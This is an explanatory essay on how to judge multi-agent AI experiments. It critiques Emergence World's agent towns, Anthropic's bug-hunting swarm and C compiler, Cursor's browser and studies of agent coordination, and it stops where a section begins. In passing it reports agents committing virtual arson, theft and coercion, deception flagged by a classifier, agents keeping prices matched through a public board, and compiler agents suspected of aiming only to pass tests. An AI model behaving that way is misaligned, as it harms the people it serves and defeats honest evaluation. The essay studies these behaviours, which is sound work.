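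The problem is common in the wider literature. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, audits 576 studies of simulated societies and finds that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. One study of how fake news spreads told its agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, including more neutral prompts, the reported effects often vanished or reversed. They changed several things at once, so the original prompts may not be the only cause.

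Giving agents loaded roles, such as selfish characters, is fine if the question is how agents in those roles behave. By that standard, Emergence World is a reasonable study of how four models respond when they can use violence in a game and are warned against it. It is much weaker evidence that agent societies turn to crime by themselves, the conclusion many readers drew. An automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), describes the arson and theft as "emergent harmful behaviors", but its summary mentions neither the arson tool nor the roles. According to the monitor, its entries aren't official OECD views.

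### More than the model differed

Akkil and colleagues call the model "the sole experimental variable", but several other things changed with it. They did keep the map, roles, tools and starting credits the same, which is more control than most demonstrations have.

The models came from different tiers as well as different companies. Akkil and colleagues describe them as matched by cost tier, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-tier model, above the smaller, cheaper Haiku, while GPT-5-mini is a cut-down version of a larger model, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are their makers' fast, cheap models. Grok also ran with its reasoning mode off. When GPT-5-mini agents fail to recharge and Sonnet agents do not, the cause could be OpenAI's training, the size of the model, or both. Another possible cause is the context window, which limits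 how much text a model can take in at once, because each model ran with its vendor's default.

The prompts also differed slightly, because each included the line "Your brain is powered by" followed by the model's name. A model trained on a lot of text about Grok's reputation for lacking guardrails might behave that way when told it is Grok. That's speculative, but it would have been easy to leave the name out.

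The agents could also read live news and search the web, though Akkil and colleagues could have switched the live feeds off. All five towns received the same weather and news schedules, but agents chose their own searches. The researchers acknowledge that this left the world partly outside their control and prevents them from tracing behaviour cleanly to any one process inside the town.

The mixed town adds another confound because each model had only some of the roles. Crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the Grok town but 0.4% of the actions of Grok's agents in the mixed town, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. But in the mixed town Grok ran only the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist, while the 4.6% also includes Anchor and Flora, two of the most combative roles. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.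 The explanation is also doubtful because Akkil and colleagues describe the other agents in the mixed town as a "low-violation majority" in one passage and a "high-violation majority" in another.

Emergence AI draws the opposite lesson from Claude's agents, which it says "adopted coercive tactics" among other models. The mixed town had two Claude agents, and one, Lovely, committed no crimes. The other, Kade, made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions. All three targeted Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade may have picked up bad norms from the neighbours, but retaliation is a simpler explanation.

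Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the behaviour had reached saturation or because restraint had emerged, but the company's account mentions that seven of the ten agents had died.

#### How many times each town ran

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report that the overall character of each town stayed the same while the numbers varied. They published one representative run per town and don't say how many runs they did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as one run per model, which is true of the published results. The unpublished runs matter because, when Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, three runs under identical rules produced between 0 and 33 crimes. A later check covers how far a single run can support a claim.

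The claim that each town kept its character depends on labels that Akkil and colleagues assigned by judgement. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population, but everyone in that town had died. The mixed town had three survivors and met their definition of collapse, but they gave it a different label. With categories this loose, results could vary a good deal and still be counted as consistent.

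Their limitations section is more careful than the coverage. In it, they make no statistical claims about which model is better and present the observations as illustrations, not causal findings. They also note that flagship models might behave differently, and that tool calls and vote counts are imperfect measures of crime and governance. Angelo still called Claude "the safest" in the headline, and readers who had seen only the company's table of outcomes could easily have concluded the same.

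### The case for long, open-ended runs

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the result. It builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, and it ends its account of the experiment by recommending "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that mathematically guarantees certain actions can't happen. Gizmodo pointed out that the company sells such software. This is a reason to check whether the recommendation depends on what happened in the simulated towns, and it mostly doesn't. The designers supplied the arson tool and could have prevented every fire by removing it. The commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the experiment, particularly as the company released the prompts and logs that make most of these criticisms possible.

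The company's scientific argument is stronger. Most tests give agents a short task and a score, while businesses want agents that run for months alongside other agents. Ravi Kokku, the company's co-founder, asked in Shaastra how anyone will know in six months whether the agents they employ are drifting from their goals, something a one-hour test can't detect.

The towns support this argument only in part. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the team's view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok agents were fighting within hours, using personalities the designers had written. The Claude town passed its first twelve measures on day one, and Akkil and colleagues themselves say that the towns had clearly diverged within a week. The best evidence for long runs comes from rarer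 events that a two-day run would have missed. An automated classifier flagged no deception in the Claude town until day ten, and Kade's retaliation came the same day.

Others who run or study such groups disagree about how much control is necessary. Adam Binksmith, co-founder of AI Digest, told Shaastra that its AI Village is not a controlled experiment and compared it to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. In the village, 15 agents work on open-ended projects with access to the real internet. Such observation is a good way to discover behaviour nobody thought to test for. *The PIMMUR Principles* sets a stricter standard for deciding whether a pattern came from the agents' interaction or from the experimenter. Emergence World can work well for discovering unexpected behaviour, but its comparison between models needs the stricter standard and doesn't meet it.

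### Reruns that would separate the explanations

Four changes to Emergence World would resolve most of the uncertainty about its prompts if each were made separately and tested over several runs.

**Removing the violent tools** would reduce recorded crime to zero by definition, so the count would be useless. Evaluators would instead need to look for substitutes, such as threats in conversation, boycotts, or votes to delete a rival. If the hostility disappears along with the tools, the tools probably encouraged it. If the agents find other ways to hurt each other, something else is driving the conflict. A milder test would keep the tools but delete the line about social dominance.

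Researchers could reword the roles by giving Anchor the description of a real mediator and giving Anchor's old text to another agent. If the crimes move with the text, the role caused them. The results of Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that this would happen with Grok. Rewording might make little difference with Claude, which committed no crimes under the original wording.

A rerun could remove the survival pressure by fixing energy at 100% and making recharging free. Agents would then no longer steal or plead poverty out of need, so any thefts and false pleas that continued would require another explanation. The GPT-5-mini agents would also live long enough to show whether they can govern themselves. Suspicions about incentives can be wrong, though. Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence in six matched pairs of runs, and crime fell in three pairs and rose in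 three.

Researchers could compare the small models from each company, without naming the model in the prompt, and then compare a small and a large model from the same company. If Haiku agents also failed to recharge, the GPT-5-mini town's extinction would look like an effect of model size. In the mixed town, the models should rotate through the roles.

If the violence persisted through all these changes, it might still come from the models' training rather than the agents' interaction. But the reruns would show how much the prompts and rules had contributed. Each rerun could take about half as long as the original, since the towns diverged within a week.

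## Compare the swarm with separate agents on the same budget

A large group of agents can achieve a lot without any coordination. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of finding a particular security flaw in an afternoon. If 45 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁵, or about 99%. Someone watching the group could easily credit teamwork for a success that came from the number of attempts.

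A swarm's output doesn't show whether coordination helped until someone compares it with the output of separate agents that had the same tokens, tools and freedom. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are the usual measure of budget because providers charge by them. Tools have to match because an agent that can run a program will catch errors that an agent that can only read it will miss. Freedom to choose what to work on is the easiest condition to overlook. If the swarm has this freedom while the separate agents follow assignments, the swarm may do better because it chose well, even if the messages between its agents didn't help.

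The right baseline also depends on whether the claim is that contact between the agents helped or that using many agents made sense at all. A swarm could beat 45 isolated agents that keep duplicating each other's work and still lose to a single agent that has the whole budget and remembers everything it has tried.

### The 45-agent search for software flaws

Anthropic set a swarm of 45 agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, and also reported what separate agents found. The swarm, which ran a model called Mythos Preview and shared a forum, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents running the same model, each assigned a different section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

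The swarm found 12.7 times as many flaws but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. Dividing by tokens is reasonable here because the swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

The searches also covered different code. Anthropic told the separate agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the swarm could look anywhere. Roughly half of what the swarm found was outside those directories. Counting only the code that both groups searched reduces the swarm's lead again.

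| Measure | Swarm | Separate agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | about 3 |
| Flaws in the core directories per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the last measure, which seems fair because chance alone could produce a ratio of 1.5 with only 21 finds on one side. If each find were an independent random event, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 2.4, and differences between runs would widen it.

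The last row is also somewhat unfair to the swarm, because it counts the tokens the swarm spent outside the core directories but not the flaws it found there. If the swarm spent half its tokens on outside code, it found about 10 flaws per million tokens inside the core, and its lead is threefold again. Anthropic's account doesn't break the tokens down by location.

#### The missing control

Anthropic gave the swarm both a forum and the freedom to choose where to look, and gave the separate agents neither. Because the two groups differed in both ways, more data on them would not settle whether the forum helped.

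| | Told where to look | Free to look anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 21 flaws, 6.5 million tokens | Not reported |
| Shared forum | Not reported | 266 flaws, 27 million tokens |

The most useful addition would be a group of 45 agents with the same 27 million tokens, no forum and the freedom to look anywhere. If they found 250 different flaws, the forum contributed very little, but if they found 80, it probably helped. The same arbiter agent should judge both groups' findings, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the same one for both groups in the original test.

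Separate agents that choose where to start would probably duplicate much of each other's work, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. A
 second group, with starting places assigned at random across all the code, would therefore be a useful comparison. If the swarm beat the first group but not the second, the forum mainly helped by spreading the agents out. That would be real coordination, but a few lines of code that assign starting places could do the same job.

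Anthropic has some evidence that the forum did more than this. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such swarms to overtake uncoordinated searching. It did not measure how much the tools or the specialising contributed. A simple test of the tools would be to give the finished ones to separate agents and count how many more flaws they find.

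Anthropic also concludes that the two methods are largely complementary, because they had only 12 finds in common. The swarm did add many flaws to what the separate agents found, more than 250 in all. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws in total, so adding them to the swarm would have contributed just nine.

The choice of model probably mattered more than any of this. A coordinated swarm running Opus 4.8, another of Anthropic's models, found 41 flaws.

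### Building a game together

In a search for flaws, an agent that misses one does no harm to the other agents' work. Anthropic also tried a task in which the agents depended on each other, building the text-based fantasy game mentioned earlier. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build it. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in each swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

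Agents proposed changes to the code, and a change counted once an agent merged it into the main version. The share of changes merged fell as swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but Anthropic found that they did this "by hardly working together at all". Anthropic measured collaboration by code sharing, which is the proportion of each file an agent worked on that other agents had written, averaged with more weight on files where the agent had written a larger part. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while one that wrote half of each scores 0.5. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent had written nearly all of each file it touched, so there was little code from other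 agents for its changes to conflict with.

A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of teamwork. Agents that keep to their own files behave much like separate agents that store their work in the same place. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while working on shared files. That is better evidence of collaboration, although code sharing was fairly low for every model.

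Better collaboration did not lead to a good game. All the swarms' games failed to run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, which adding more agents with the same taste wouldn't fix. Anthropic doesn't report a game made by a single agent with the same number of tokens, so we can learn from the test how agents in a swarm divide their work, but not whether the swarm was worth using.

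### Which kinds of task gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison missing from the game test. Kim and colleagues tested single agents and four kinds of team on six collections of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In the other three, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents all talked to each other, or both. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same throughout and capped the total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

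The table below leaves out the two kinds of team whose members could talk directly to each other. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Separate agents | Agents under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
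| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis gained most because it splits into parts that agents can work on independently. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In an orchestrated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary step. Agents that talked to each other without an orchestrator did slightly better than a single agent on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but much worse at crafting (−42%).

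The column for separate agents is the most useful for judging a demonstration. In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 35% with one agent to about 55% with separate agents and 63% with an orchestrator, so about 20 of the 28 percentage points gained came without any contact between agents. A demonstrator who compared only the orchestrated team with the single agent would have attributed the whole gain to coordination.

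The losses in that column are less informative because Kim and colleagues joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. That is a severe handicap when a task has one right answer. Separate agents with a sensible way to choose between their answers might do much better on web research than they do in the table.

It is also unclear how well the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues write that they gave single agents and teams the same computing budget, but they also report that teams had an overhead of 58% to 515% compared with a single agent. They describe this overhead as messages in one passage and as extra tokens in another. If the teams did use more tokens, some of their gain in financial analysis came from those extra tokens, and their losses at crafting would have been larger on an equal budget.

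As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, adding agents changed performance by −0.3%. I trust the broad pattern more than the threshold, because the teams had at most four agents, the models date from 2025, and the software results are based on 20 tasks per model. The best team did 2.1% worse than a single agent at fixing software, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 160.

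*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines how the number of agents affects the cost of building applications, and reports that about eight is the most efficient. Each agent used the fewest tokens at that size, but total tokens kept rising as the group grew, and an agent can use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do. The result doesn't show that eight agents build a better application than one agent does, or that they build it more cheaply.

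### Cursor's web browser

Public demonstrations are usually much larger than these experiments and have weaker controls. In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced in a post that a swarm had built a web browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that the post had over 6 million views, helped by Truell's statement that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. In the company's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported over a million lines of code and concluded that hundreds of agents can make real progress together on one project.

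#### Did the browser work?

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) describes trying to build the browser from the published code two days after Lin's post and getting 34 errors. The blogger also checked the last 100 versions and found none that compiled cleanly. This was a fair criticism of what Cursor had published, which included no build instructions and no version known to work. But embedding-shapes was wrong to suggest that the browser had never been able to build.

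After Cursor added build instructions, the developer Simon Willison built the browser and loaded real pages with some glitches, as he describes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. During the interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he watched it load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN with JavaScript switched off, and all three were slow but usable. The broken versions were partly deliberate. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that when every change had to be perfect, one small error could stop the whole system, so Cursor let agents introduce small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards.

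"Kind of works" was therefore accurate, but the claim that the agents built the browser from scratch was less accurate. They used a modified copy of Taffy, an existing library that handles two of the main ways a web page arranges its contents. One agent also added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents that were writing one. Lin told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves, and a later run corrected this with a list of banned libraries.

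The code was also poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm assesses. The firm sells the tool that produced the score, but Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, also called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" in comments quoted by R&D World. Cursor never presented the browser as a finished product, so bad code doesn't refute its claims, but it weakens the case that the browser shows a swarm can replace a software team.

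#### Who organised the agents?

The agents had a lot of help. Cursor put the official web standards in the repository, and the system compared screenshots of rendered pages with reference images. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, but Lin's team rewrote the instructions between runs.

People also designed the organisation, over several attempts. Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Agents failed to release their claims, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Replacing this locking system helped somewhat, but the agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. The team then tried a planner with an executor and a judge, and later an executor that did nearly everything. In the final design, planners create tasks and workers carry them out. Workers do not communicate with each other, and they communicate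 with planners only through a report at the end of each task.

Lin notes that this structure resembles how some software teams operate. People at Cursor chose it after discarding several others, so it was scripted, although Lin suggests that it may be "emergent behavior" because nobody trained the models to work this way. When the agents had to organise themselves, they failed. The slowdown with 20 agents is among the project's more informative results because it shows that contact between agents can make a group worse.

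#### One agent and one engineer

embedding-shapes was annoyed enough by the publicity to try building a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. It displayed Willison's blog almost correctly, apart from one missing image. Willison had previously thought that a project like this would need a sophisticated system of many agents and millions of lines of code.

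This comparison is useful but unequal. An engineer steered the single agent throughout, while Cursor's agents ran unattended and were trying to build much more of a browser. The comparison does show that a browser's ability to display ordinary web pages is not, by itself, evidence that building it needed a swarm.

Cursor's better argument was about speed. Before using a swarm, Lin's team had a system that could build a simple browser without JavaScript, but Lin judged that a single agent would take far too long to build a complete browser. The team wanted to know whether spending ten times as much on computing would produce ten times as much useful work. The published accounts don't answer this, because they report lines of code and changes per hour, and a swarm can produce plenty of both without getting closer to a working browser.

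A full-scale control would be very expensive. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. A smaller control would still be informative. Cursor could give groups of one, ten and a hundred agents the same modest token budget, standards and reference images, then count how many test pages each group's browser displays correctly.

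### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks in early 2026 and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, and Carlini reports that it can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

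The agents had no orchestrator and no way to send messages. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose another. A similar method failed at Cursor, but Cursor's agents all had to update a single file, while Carlini's created one for each task. The two projects also used different models, so the file arrangement may not explain why Carlini's project succeeded.

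Carlini wrote that most of the human effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents, including finding high-quality test suites, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or making the compiler faster. The agents chose most of their own tasks, usually the most obvious next problem, but they relied on failing tests to identify the problems.

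#### Which claims held

Outside programmers tested the compiler within weeks. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compares it with GCC, the standard free compiler for Linux. The new compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the final stage, which links the pieces into a working program, failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini had already disclosed that the compiler's own assembler and linker were buggy and that Anthropic's demonstration used GCC's instead. The compiler also relied on GCC for a small part of the start-up code on x86 processors, so it can build Linux only with some help from GCC.

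The most quoted result concerned SQLite, a widely used database. The version built with the new compiler gave correct answers but ran a set of queries 737 times more slowly than GCC's version, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. That number is misleading because one query took about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found that eight standard test programs lost more than 70% of their performance on average. Both results are bad, but Carlini had warned that the compiler's output was slower than GCC's with optimisations off.

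A more serious worry was that the agents had built a compiler that could only pass its tests. Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler*. But Lattner also saw signs that the agents had aimed at passing tests, and expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond them. That prediction was too pessimistic, at least for the part of C that random testing covers.

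Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs, checked this directly. In earlier tests by someone else, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr had a coding agent fix each bug he found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no errors. Regehr noted that the result could easily have been different, because a compiler fitted too closely to its original tests might have been beyond repair. However, the bugs were basic ones that a serious compiler would not have, and the agents needed an outsider to find them.

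The agents worked from scratch in the sense that they had no internet access. But Lattner found that GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang, had strongly shaped the design, and considered the code of both part of the model's training data.

#### Did it need 16 agents?

These checks all test the finished compiler, so they don't show whether the team mattered. Carlini does compare models, reporting that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real projects. This suggests that the better model was an important part of the result, but it doesn't show what effect the number of agents had.

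The best evidence on whether adding agents helps comes from a point where the project got stuck. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and having 16 agents did not help because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved this by dividing the task. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in one of those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let different agents work on different bugs again. The agents had not found this solution themselves, and it required a finished compiler to compare against, which a team building something new would not have.

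Kim and colleagues' results fit this episode well, since extra agents were useful only when the work came in independent pieces. A direct test would give one agent the same $20,000, the same tests and the same method of dividing the kernel. If 16 agents working for two weeks did 16 times the work of one, the single agent would need about 32 weeks. The swarm would then be much faster, even if the single agent's compiler were just as good.

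## Test whether the agents influence one another

A swarm can beat separate agents even if its members ignore one another, for instance because someone gave them good starting points. Agents can also influence one another without making progress, as when Carlini's compiler agents overwrote each other's kernel fixes and the project got stuck. Influence therefore has to be tested separately, by changing what an agent receives from the others and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If nobody can rerun the swarm, statistics on the logs can give some evidence of influence, but they are easier to misread.

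### Cut, delay or scramble the messages

The simplest test is an ablation that removes only the message channel. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Waggle* while testing their own coordination method. In one task, each agent held part of a data set and the group had to work out an answer that depended on all of it. In another, agents on a grid had to switch their lights in unison, and in a third, they had to surround a moving prey. The table compares agents that could send ordinary messages with matched agents that could not.

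| Task | Agents | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining data (success rate) | 16 | 10.7% | 74.7% |
| Combining data (success rate) | 64 | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Switching lights together (score) | 16 | 0.30 | 3.40 |
| Switching lights together (score) | 64 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Surrounding prey (score) | 16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Surrounding prey (score) | 64 | 7.00 | 0.99 |

Messages greatly raised the success rate when 16 agents combined data. Groups of 64 also sent nine messages per agent, but messages raised their success rate by less than three percentage points. Heavy message traffic is therefore poor evidence that the messages achieve anything. Agents without messages still got about one answer in ten right, so a success rate above zero doesn't prove that agents communicated.

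The oddest result is that 64 agents chasing prey caught it seven times as often without messages. A capture requires agents or walls on all four sides of the prey. This probably happens by accident more often in a crowd, and the messages may have drawn agents away from useful positions. Whether messages raise or lower the score, the change is a sign that the agents influence one another.

Removing one communication channel tests only whether the agents influence one another through that channel. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, kept matching prices through a public board after they could no longer send direct messages. Anyone planning such a test should first list everything one agent can change and another can see, including shared files, databases and job queues.

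Blanking out the messages may also make agents fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn of this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* and recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. Few people can retrain a language model for this purpose, but testers can at least rewrite the prompt so that it doesn't call for communication. Otherwise, an agent told to agree on a plan with its colleagues may spend the whole run waiting for a reply.

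Delaying the messages avoids some of this problem. If an agent usually changes course a minute after another agent's message, and a ten-minute delay postpones the change by ten minutes, the agent is almost certainly responding to the message. The experimenter can also scramble the messages, replacing each one with a message from a different run so that the inbox looks normal but its contents are irrelevant. If behaviour stays the same, the agents were not using the contents. If it gets worse, the experimenter should compare the result with a run without messages, because irrelevant messages can mislead agents as well as deprive them of information.

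### Informative messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues used scrambling to expose a mistake in earlier research on emergent communication, in which small neural networks learn to signal to each other from scratch. They distinguish positive signalling, where a message reflects what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does. Most of the measures then in use detected only positive signalling.

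In their experiment, two agents played a simple game whose payoffs changed every round. Before acting, each agent sent the other a symbol. In the smallest version of the game, the symbols predicted their senders' next actions fairly well, scoring 0.187 on a measure where random symbols scored 0.001. It looked as if the agents had learned to announce their plans.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. These agents could not have been communicating, yet the score was 0.198, compared with 0.202 for agents trained with the channel working. The two groups' average rewards were also almost the same, at 1.42 and 1.43. In 89% of the test games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent. The symbols matched the actions because the same network produced both. When the researchers used separate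 networks for symbols and actions, the score fell to 0.028.

Language-model agents can create the same illusion for a different reason. Many harnesses have an agent write its plan, action and message in a single reply. If an agent announces that it will translate chapter two and then does so, its message is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if no other agent read it.

Checking only whether one agent's messages correlate with another's actions can miss real influence. Lowe and colleagues give the example of an agent that always announces its next move truthfully and a partner that always chooses the best response. The payoffs change every round, so the best response to the same announcement also changes. Over many rounds, the announcements and responses appear unrelated, even though the partner uses every message.

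To test for influence, researchers hold the situation fixed, change only the message, and measure how much the receiver's choices shift. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, treats a high score on this measure as the proper evidence of communication. The test is easy to run with language models because an experimenter can save everything an agent had read before a decision, change one message, and generate a hundred replies to each version.

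In one such experiment, run by Anthropic, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Because the experimenters controlled the reports, the fall is direct evidence that the false ones made the agents' decisions worse.

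### Compare the logs with shuffled data

With only the logs of a finished run, the usual approach is to measure how closely the agents' actions fit together and compare this with a null model. A common measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For two quantities X and Y, the formula is:

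I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x)p(y) is how often they would occur together if X and Y were unrelated.

#### Two agents copying a broadcast

Suppose a broadcast sends a random 0 or 1 each minute, and two agents that have never been in contact both copy it. Half the time both output 0, and half the time both output 1. Each case contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit to the mutual information between their outputs, for a total of 1 bit. This is the maximum for two binary outputs, even though neither agent influences the other.

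Shuffling all of one agent's outputs can rule out coincidence but not a common cause such as the broadcast. The shuffle removes the match between agents, so the real data look far more coordinated than the shuffled data. A better null model shuffles outputs only among minutes with the same broadcast. The agents always did the same thing within those minutes, so shuffling changes nothing, and the broadcast fully explains the apparent coordination.

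#### Two switches and one lamp

Suppose two agents each control a switch for the same lamp, and the lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions, a rule logicians call exclusive-or. Each agent sets its switch by tossing a coin.

| Agent A | Agent B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | Off |

If you know only A's switch, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so you have 0 bits of information about it. The same is true of B's switch. If you know both, you know whether the lamp is on, which is 1 bit. Information available only from the combination is called synergy.

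Synergy alone does not show that a group is more than the sum of its parts. These agents are tossing coins, and the mutual information between them is zero. The synergy comes from the wiring of the lamp. A high synergy score in a swarm may likewise come from the rules of the task.

#### Short runs look coordinated

Both measures are also too high when there is little data. Two unrelated coins tossed ten times each show about 0.09 bits of mutual information on average, by chance. A pair of coins taken together shows about 0.28 bits with a third, unrelated coin. Shuffled data have much the same error, so analysts compare a score with the scores of many shuffled copies of the data instead of with zero.

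### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl's study is a careful attempt to apply these ideas to language-model agents. It also shows how much the results depend on the choice of null model.

Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the agents get the same feedback, that the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents there are.

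Identical agents usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 137, and all search by repeatedly halving the range. They soon guess 13 each, which totals 130 and is too low, then 14 each, which totals 140 and is too high. To succeed, seven must guess 14 while three guess 13, and nobody can tell them who should guess which.

In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness would be expected to help in a game where the problem is agents behaving identically, and the increase suggests that some groups succeeded more through luck than coordination.

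#### Three versions of the prompt

For the main experiment, Riedl randomly assigned groups of ten agents to three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

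#### What Riedl measured

Riedl sorted each agent's guesses into high and low, relative to an equal share of the target, and calculated several measures from them. One compares the group's error with the individual guesses as predictors of the next error:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, and t is the round. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual agents' contributions does. The measure can miss synergy, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.

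Another measure calculates, for pairs of agents, how much of the information about their next guesses is available only from both current guesses together. A third measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best pair does. Separately, a regression tests whether individual agents consistently guess higher or lower than the others or change their guesses at different rates.

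The null models include two kinds of shuffle. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable roles but leaves the group's total unchanged. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, so each round's guesses stay together but the longer sequence is lost. Agents that respond separately to the same feedback would also produce a sequence, so their results might differ from the second null model even without coordination. Riedl therefore added a baseline of simulated agents that mechanically follow the halving strategy, and looked for patterns beyond the ones they produced.

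#### What each condition produced

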